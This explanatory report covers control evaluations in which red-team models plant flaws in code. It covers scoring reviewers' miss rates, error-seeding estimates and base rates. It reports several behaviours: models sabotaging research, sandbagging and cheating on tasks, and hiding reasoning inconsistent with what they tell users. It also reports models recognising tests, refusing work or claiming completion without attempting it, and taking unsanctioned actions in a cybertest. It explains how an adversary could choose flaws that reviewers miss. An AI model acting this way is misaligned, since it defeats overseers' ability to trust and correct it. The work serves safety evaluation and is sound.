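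The distance between a flaw and its effect also varies. In the postage program, the wrong comparison is a few lines from the wrong price. A memory leak may cause no trouble until the program has run for hours, and a data-loading mistake may appear only after training, as a lower score that any earlier step could have caused. An agent repairing the program has to work backwards from the symptom to the flaw, while a reviewer has to read the faulty line and foresee an effect that may appear much later, in another part of the system.

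## Measuring how well a model can plant flaws

A red team that plants flaws for a control evaluation needs a way to score them. None of the studies of mutants, training bugs or reviewers proposes one, but their results show several ways a score can go wrong. The four requirements below are inferences from those results.

### What a score has to establish

Suppose a red-team model has to add a surcharge for remote addresses to the postage program and plant a flaw while doing so. If a reviewer approves the code, the evaluator doesn't yet know whether the model succeeded.

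A submission may contain no flaw at all. More than a quarter of the intended bugs in BuggyMLE's initial collection had no material effect. Unless someone confirms that the program now does something wrong, harmless edits count as successes, and a model that made only harmless edits could get the best score. Someone also has to audit the test oracle, because a faulty one can mark good code as flawed, as happened in RTLReviewBench. Such errors are concentrated among the flaws that reviewers "missed", so those are the most important to check.

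Apart from the planted flaw, the code also has to do what was requested. Mutation studies avoid this problem because they start from a finished program, whereas a red-team model often writes the work and the flaw together. If the task was to add a surcharge and the surcharge is missing, whoever asked for it will send the code back, and the flaw will never take effect. An evaluator who ignores this will count some useless submissions as successes. The opposite error can also occur. If a reviewer rejects sloppy work because of an accidental mistake, the planted flaw counts as caught even if the reviewer never noticed it.

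Resemblance to natural flaws matters mainly after someone finds the flaw. A reviewer who finds an ordinary-looking slip will probably have it fixed and move on, but one who finds a bizarre flaw might start to question the model. A score that ignores resemblance doesn't distinguish these cases. The evaluator also has to say how they measured resemblance, or readers may take a match in failing tests as evidence that the code looks natural. The best comparison is probably with the same model's accidental bugs, which differed from its deliberate ones in BugPilot. This is still the least essential of the four requirements, and an evaluator who only wants to know how often flaws go undetected can skip it.

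Finally, a reviewer has to have missed the flaw, and the evaluator has to identify that reviewer, because a careless one can make a crude flaw look subtle. The evaluator should also report the reviewer's instructions, since different instructions considerably changed some models' miss rates in RTLReviewBench. The reviewer's false-alarm rate should be reported too, because it is harder to get a flaw past a reviewer that rejects most correct work than past one that approves nearly everything.

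A made-up record of 100 submissions shows how much these checks can change a score:

| Submission | Number | Accepted by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit | 25 | 18 |
| Real flaw, assigned work unfinished | 15 | 3 |
| Real flaw, assigned work finished | 60 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 45 |

An evaluator who counted every acceptance would report a success rate of 45%, which measures neither how often the model succeeds nor how often the reviewer misses a real flaw. Both of those rates are useful. Only 24 of the submissions really succeeded, so the model's success rate per attempt is 24%. The reviewer's miss rate on finished work with a real flaw is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%.

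### Why one success rate is not enough

Readers can't tell from a success rate alone, even a correct one, how many tries the model had or whether it got feedback. In Kiele and colleagues' experiment with hidden tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 12% of the HumanEval problems in one try, and on 84% with up to three tries and feedback. Three independent tries with a 12% chance each would produce at least one success only about 32% of the time (1 − 0.88³), so most of the improvement probably came from the feedback.

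The number of tries an evaluator should allow depends on what a company would do after rejecting the model's code. If the company returns the code with comments, the model can use them to try again, but if it stops using the model after the first suspicious flaw, only the first try counts.

The same miss rate could be alarming if one flaw is enough to cause the harm, but fairly reassuring if several have to get through. If the miss rate is 40% and reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of three flaws gets through is 78% (1 − 0.6³), while the chance that all three do is only 6% (0.4³).

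Nor is the model's name enough to identify what the evaluator tested, since GPT-4o's scores for writing mutants depended heavily on the setup.

Evaluations also need to report typical and best results separately, as a cybersecurity test illustrates. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The Decoder reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that the model always gets stuck about two thirds of the way through, while one who saw only the best result might conclude that it always succeeds.

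The same reasoning should apply to planted flaws, though UK AISI doesn't make that connection. The typical result estimates how often a flaw would get through, while the best result shows what the safeguards may have to withstand. But a best result means little without the number of attempts, because the best of 100 attempts will usually beat the best of ten by an equally skilful model.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

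A high score is relatively easy to interpret. If the flaws are real and the reviewer is competent, the model can do at least that well. A low score doesn't set a limit in the same way, because it combines how often the model really tried with how often it succeeded when it did:

measured success rate = share of tasks on which the model really tried × success rate on those tasks

A score of 20% could come from a model that tries on every task and succeeds on a fifth of them, or from one that tries on a quarter of the tasks and succeeds on 80% of those. An evaluator who mistook the second model for the first would badly underestimate its ability, and might approve safeguards tested only against a weak opponent.

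A model may refuse to plant a flaw. Refusals are usually visible, so an evaluator can count them separately and calculate the success rate on the remaining tasks. A model may also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it can. This is much harder to detect, because a deliberately clumsy flaw can look exactly like a less capable model's best attempt.

Better instructions, more attempts or extra training may bring out more of a model's ability. Evaluators call this elicitation. Training seems to have done this for the small model behind SWE-at-Scale. If a model still scores poorly after serious elicitation, a lack of ability becomes a more plausible explanation. How much elicitation is enough is a matter of judgement, so outside reviewers have argued with developers about it.

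### METR's review of a sabotage risk report

One such argument concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that the model would sabotage work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall conclusion that the risk is "very low but not negligible", but finds several of the supporting arguments less satisfactory.

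Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR rated its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain", the lowest rating it gave any of the report's claims. The assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected models could recognise as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long software tasks. None of this was evidence of a hidden plan, but METR thought the assessment might have missed other misbehaviour too.

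METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. The report said none of them thought so. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, though it was very unsure how much this mattered.

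The tests of covert behaviour had problems in both directions:

- **A low score that didn't count.** Opus 4.6 did poorly on a test of whether it could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Anthropic itself had no confidence in the result, because it had clearly failed to elicit the model's full ability.
- **A high score that may have been wrong.** Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when instructed to do so. METR expected that training could raise the score further. But Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower.

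The second case shows that elicitation and scoring are separate problems. Better elicitation would not have corrected the scoring, and even a correctly scored test would not have shown what the model could do with more training.

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 added little risk through code backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. It only "mostly" agreed that the model added little risk through "diffuse sandbagging", where a model does slightly poor safety research across many tasks. That argument depended more on Anthropic's assessment of whether the model was inclined to do this. METR recommended having a red team test the review of pull requests, and said that strong conclusions about a model's ability to hide its reasoning would require methods such as further training.

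Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. In its review of the revised version, METR still rates the claim about hiding misaligned goals "Uncertain" and maintains both major objections. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the reviews, but the only redaction it obtained was a rewording of one minor point. METR says it would have been less confident that the risk was low if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but weaker evidence against subtle flaws, which might take much longer to discover.

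Setting an upper limit has not become easier with newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for the results to show where its abilities end. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

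### Would models do it unasked?

Those side-task tests instructed the model to misbehave, but UK AISI has also studied whether models sabotage work without being asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another model played the users and invented the output of the software tools.

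Each scenario gave the assistant either a research goal it might dislike, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, or an ordinary one, such as improving a model's mathematics. In some scenarios, the research would change the assistant itself. Sabotage meant doing the research badly on purpose, whether by planting a flaw in code or in some other way, such as choosing a poor experiment.

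Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. A judge model flagged a small share of runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm, usually because the assistant had a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice.

When sabotage is rare, most flags will be false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, and a model sabotages one run in 1,000. In 1,000 runs, the judge will flag about 20 honest ones and at most one real case, so about 95% of its flags will be wrong. Without human checks, an evaluator would report sabotage at about 20 times the true rate.

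Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, especially when they objected to its purpose. In scenarios where they worked alone, they often signalled that a task was complete without attempting it. The conversation showed that this was a refusal, but an evaluator who saw only the missing work might mistake it for incompetence or sabotage.

The refusal rate depends on how the evaluator counts. After a refusal, the model running each scenario often went back to an earlier point in the conversation and tried a different approach, creating a new version of the conversation. Suppose an assistant refuses in the first two versions and helps in the third. Its refusal rate is 0% if only the last version counts, 100% if any refusal counts, and 67% if the evaluator averages over all three. Souly and colleagues report these three measures separately, for the same reason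 that a red team's typical and best results need separate figures.

A second study, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested newer models (Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) in 297 scenarios and again found no unprompted sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so refusals can't explain the absence of sabotage in their results. The study could still have missed rare sabotage, since a model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of sabotaging none of the 297.

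UK AISI also tested whether the models would continue sabotage that had already begun in the history they were given. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and the history included reasoning about it, its private reasoning was inconsistent with what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI considers this test less direct evidence about real use, because a deployed model may never be given such a history. But a model that is unlikely to start sabotage could still continue sabotage that another model started.

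### Models that know they are being tested

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which is the main difficulty with all these results. Souly and colleagues separate two possible clues. The environment can give the test away, for example through fake-looking output from a software tool. So can the task itself, because few users ask a model to help make its successor less inclined to preserve itself.

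Souly and colleagues had some success in removing the first clue. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulation, the best model could distinguish the results from real use by UK AISI staff only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, mainly because the tasks were unusually sensitive. They point out that this may not matter if a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, but that would require real tasks of this kind to look as test-like as the simulated ones. They also acknowledge that their scenarios could miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

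In the second study, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. This doesn't prove that they noticed without being asked, or that noticing changed what they did. The size of any such effect is still largely unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it had been unaware of the test. Without one, an evaluator can't tell whether to adjust a clean result slightly or disregard it.

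Clean results also apply only to the models and situations that researchers tested. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test on July 28. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had internet access, and some safety filters were off. It was not in either sabotage study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

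## Estimating what reviewers miss from planted flaws

Software testers in the early 1970s knew how many errors they had found in a program but not how many were left. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting extra errors and using the share that testers found to estimate how many of the original errors remained. The technique became known as error seeding. An evaluator who plants flaws to find out what reviewers miss relies on much the same reasoning.

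### Planting errors to count the real ones

Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a teaching page, has an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted errors and 219 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found about 73% of the natural errors too:

estimated natural errors = natural errors found ÷ share of planted errors found = 219 ÷ 0.73 = 300

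About 81 natural errors therefore remain, along with 27 planted ones. The page includes a standard warning that someone may forget to remove the planted ones.

Biologists count animals in a similar way. Suppose they catch 50 fish, tag them and put them back. A week later they catch 40 fish, of which 10 have tags. A quarter of the second catch is tagged, so the 50 tagged fish are probably about a quarter of the population, and the population is about 200. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, traces error seeding, which uses planted errors in place of tagged animals, to these "capture-recapture" methods.

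Mills also used planted errors to argue that a program has no natural errors left. Suppose testers find all 99 planted errors and no natural ones. If the program did contain one natural error, it would be equally likely to come anywhere in the order in which the 100 errors are found, and the testers would have missed it only if it came last. The chance of that is 1%, so they can be 99% confident that there isn't one. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits when testers find only some of the errors.

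### Are planted errors as hard to find as natural ones?

That 99% holds only if natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If these testers would never notice the natural error, finding 99 planted errors is no evidence about whether it exists.

Farr considered the assumption impossible to check, especially late in development. By then testers have removed the easy natural errors, leaving only subtle ones, while a batch of planted errors probably includes some easy ones. The testers would then find a larger share of the planted errors than of the natural ones, and the estimate would be too low.

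*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test of the assumption that planted and natural errors are roughly equally hard to find. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job, and made 408 faulty versions with one planted error each. They measured how long each version ran, on average, before it failed. Some planted errors were very hard to find and others weren't, and the same was true of the natural errors. The researchers took this as support for the assumption.

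However, two related assumptions failed. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so planting the right number of each type isn't enough to make the set representative. Planted errors also sometimes interfered with natural ones, and occasionally even corrected them.

The support for assuming that planted and real flaws are equally hard to find is also weaker than it sounds. Two collections of flaws can both range from easy to very hard and still differ considerably in average difficulty, which the formula depends on. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021) notes that no large-scale study had yet examined how finding planted bugs with fuzzers differs from finding real ones.

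*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) mostly relies on a more modest claim, that the number of surviving mutants is an ordinal measure of the defects left in a program, which shows which of two results is larger but not by how much. Equivalent mutants distort this comparison less, because they add the same number of survivors to every tool's total on the same program. But the ranking still depends on the coupling effect, which has much better support for artificial faults than for real ones.

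### Reviewers in place of traps

Researchers can avoid planted errors altogether by having two people inspect the same work. The errors that the first inspector finds act as the tagged animals, and those that both find are the recaptures. Farr credits an early version, with two testing teams, to Rudner, and objects that few organisations can afford a second team. The estimate is:

estimated errors = errors found by A × errors found by B ÷ errors found by both

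Estimating the total from the overlap between two inspectors' findings avoids the question of whether planted errors resemble natural ones, but it still requires all the natural errors to be equally easy to find. Suppose a document has 20 easy errors, each of which an inspector has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Each inspector finds about 20 errors (18 easy and two hard). They have about 16.4 in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 16.4, or about 24 errors, when there are 40. Between them the inspectors have found almost 24 errors, so they would conclude that hardly any were left.

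Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several such formulas on data from inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none was accurate enough. They recommended the "jackknife" estimator, which allows some errors to be harder to find than others. For k inspectors, its simplest version is:

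estimated errors = errors found + (k − 1)/k × errors that exactly one inspector found

The idea is that if many errors were each found by only one inspector, there are likely others that nobody found. In the example above, this formula estimates about 27 errors with two inspectors and about 33 with five. Both estimates are better than 24, but still well short of 40.

Attempts to correct for the shortfall using past experience have had mixed results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, proposed a correction of this kind and found that it helped. Briand and colleagues found that adjusting estimates by the errors seen in earlier inspections had limits both in theory and in their data. The bias can also change direction. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used natural defects in requirements documents from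 a university course, the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

False alarms can push an estimate up. Ecologists have a similar problem when they misidentify animals, and *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares false matches in a computer search to the resulting "ghost individuals". Two reviewers seldom imagine the same defect, so false alarms add to what each reviewer finds without adding much to the overlap. Someone therefore has to confirm the reported defects before they go into the formula.

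Language models have made extra reviewers cheap, which answers Farr's objection about cost, but several runs of one model are not independent. Mahmud asked each of three models for five answers on every circuit in RTLReviewBench, and all five agreed about 93% of the time. Two runs of the same model would report nearly the same flaws, and because of this overlap the formula would estimate that almost none were left to find.

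### Error seeding with the circuit reviews

The true number of flaws in RTLReviewBench's 42 shared designs is known, so we can use them to see how wrong a seeding estimate can be. The calculation is only an illustration, since Mahmud didn't use the data this way and each flaw counts 12 times, once per reviewer.

Suppose an evaluator knows that the reviewers caught 495 of the 504 mutants and 476 natural flaws, but not how many natural flaws there were. The reviewers caught 98.2% of the mutants, so:

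estimated natural flaws = 476 ÷ 0.982 ≈ 485

The evaluator would infer that the reviewers had missed about nine natural flaws. They had missed 28.

Bad luck with the sample of mutants is an unlikely explanation. Mahmud's 95% interval for the miss rate on mutants runs from 0.8% to 3.4%. Even at 3.4%, the estimated total would be 476 ÷ 0.966, or about 493, which implies 17 misses.

The choice of mutants matters more. In Mahmud's full set of 50, reviewers missed mutants that swap the two outcomes of a conditional expression 5% of the time. If the evaluator had used only this type, the estimate would have been about 501, or 25 misses, which is nearly right. With the other five types, it would have been 480, or only four misses. The evaluator couldn't tell which estimate to believe without already knowing how often the reviewers missed natural flaws.

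The mutants also don't rank the reviewers reliably. Six of the 12 reviewers caught every mutant, so the formula implies that they missed nothing, but together they missed 11 natural flaws. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and would rank below all six, although it was the only reviewer to catch every natural flaw. These differences are small enough to be partly chance. Llama 3.3 70B did worst on both kinds of flaw, so mutants may still be enough to identify a very poor reviewer.

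### What a perfect score rules out

A reviewer that catches every planted flaw in a test may still miss some flaws of exactly the same kind. If its true miss rate is p, and the flaws are an independent random sample, the chance that it catches all 100 flaws in a test is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

With a miss rate of 1%, this is 37%, so a perfect score would be no surprise. With a miss rate of 3%, it is just under 5%. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set the chance to 5% and solve for p:

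p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

An evaluator who sees no misses in 100 flaws can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of flaws approximates this upper limit when there are no misses. The six reviewers that caught all 42 mutants could still have a miss rate of up to about 7% on mutants like these. For zero misses in 114 flaws, Mahmud gives an upper limit of 3.2%, slightly higher than the 2.6% from dividing 3 by 114, because his interval allows for error in both directions.

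Even at a 3% miss rate, a model with 23 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one flaw past reviewers. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need to plant about 3,000 flaws and have reviewers catch them all. If reviewers miss one flaw in 100 instead of none, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 3% to 4.7%.

The flaws also have to test the reviewer independently. If a reviewer catches a hundred versions of the same mistake, the formula still gives 3%, but the result may reveal little more than catching one version would, since a reviewer that understands the mistake will probably catch them all.

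### When real flaws are rare

Half the modules in RTLReviewBench are flawed. In ordinary work, a model would presumably have sabotaged a far smaller share, so any given alarm would be less likely to indicate sabotage. The same base-rate problem affected the judge model in UK AISI's sabotage study.

Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended reasoning was among the most accurate single reviewers, catching 97.4% of flawed modules and wrongly rejecting 1.8% of correct ones. Suppose it reviews 100,000 pieces of work, of which one in 1,000 is flawed:

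- **Flawed items:** there are 100, and it catches about 97.
- **Correct items:** there are 99,900, and it rejects 1.8% of them, or about 1,798.
- **Alarms:** it raises about 1,895 in all, and 97 ÷ 1,895 is about 5%.

In the benchmark, by contrast, 111 of the same reviewer's 113 alarms were right. Its detection rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both settings, and only the number of correct items differs.

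The difference is even larger for reviewers that reject more correct work:

| Reviewer | Flaws caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real, half flawed | Alarms that are real, 1 in 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended reasoning | 97.4% | 1.8% | 98% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 11.4% | 90% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 63% | 0.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the same number of flaws as Haiku, and its alarms look nearly as trustworthy when half the test set is flawed. When flaws are rare, a person would have to check over 100 of Sonnet's alarms to find one real flaw, compared with about 20 of Haiku's. A company that couldn't check that many might tell the reviewer to object less often, or its staff might stop reading the alarms carefully. Either would raise the miss rate above the one measured in the evaluation.

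The 5% is very uncertain because Haiku's false-alarm rate comes from two mistakes in 114 correct modules. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.2% to 6.2%, so the share of alarms that are real could be anywhere from under 2% to about 30%. Evaluators can narrow this range with little effort by adding correct items, which don't require anyone to plant a flaw, though someone still has to verify that they are correct.

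Requiring two different models to agree can also reduce false alarms. When Mahmud counted a module as flawed only if both Haiku 5.5, without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it, false alarms fell to one in 114 and misses stayed at four, the same as for Haiku alone. If one item in 1,000 were flawed, about 10% of alarms would be real.

A test set in which half the items are flawed may also overstate how well human reviewers perform in practice, because frequent flaws keep them alert. Designers of radar surveillance systems found that operators who watch for very rare aircraft need some artificial ones on the screen to stay attentive. Similarly, reviewers who haven't seen a flaw for months may look less carefully than those who find one in every second program. This effect can't occur in a model that reviews each item separately.

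### When an adversary chooses the flaws

Both the seeding estimate and the 3% limit treat the flaws in a test as a random sample of the flaws reviewers will meet later. This can be roughly true for honest mistakes, but a model trying to get flaws past reviewers may avoid the kinds they usually catch.

Suppose a reviewer always misses the same 1% of the flaws a model could plant and catches the rest. A random sample of 100 flaws has a 37% chance of including none of that 1%, in which case the reviewer gets a perfect score. If the model later planted flaws at random, about one in 100 would get through. If it could recognise the flaws this reviewer misses, it could plant only those, and all of them would get through. The 3% limit would still be correct in both cases, because it applies to the share of possible flaws that the reviewer misses, not to how often an adversary picks them.

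Mahmud's results give a rough idea of how much a model could gain by choosing where to plant flaws. He set aside 22 of the 114 designs as especially hard because at least half of the reviewers had misjudged the flawed or the correct version. All four of the flaws that Claude Haiku 5.5 missed without extended reasoning were in those 22 designs, so it missed 18% of the flaws there, compared with 3.5% overall. A model that planted flaws only in designs like these would have succeeded about five times as often as the overall figure suggests.

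This exaggerates what a real adversary could do, because Mahmud chose the hard designs after seeing the reviewers' mistakes, including Haiku's. A deployed model would have to predict those mistakes, and how well it could do that depends on what it knows about the reviewer and whether it sees the results of earlier reviews. Its success rate could therefore fall anywhere between the random figure and the hindsight one.

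In control evaluations, a red team chooses the flaws, so the miss rate reflects the team's skill at choosing. That is closer to what the evaluator wants to know about a scheming model. But evaluators can't use the same flaws to estimate how many honest mistakes reviewers miss, because the red team picks flaws that are unusually hard to catch.
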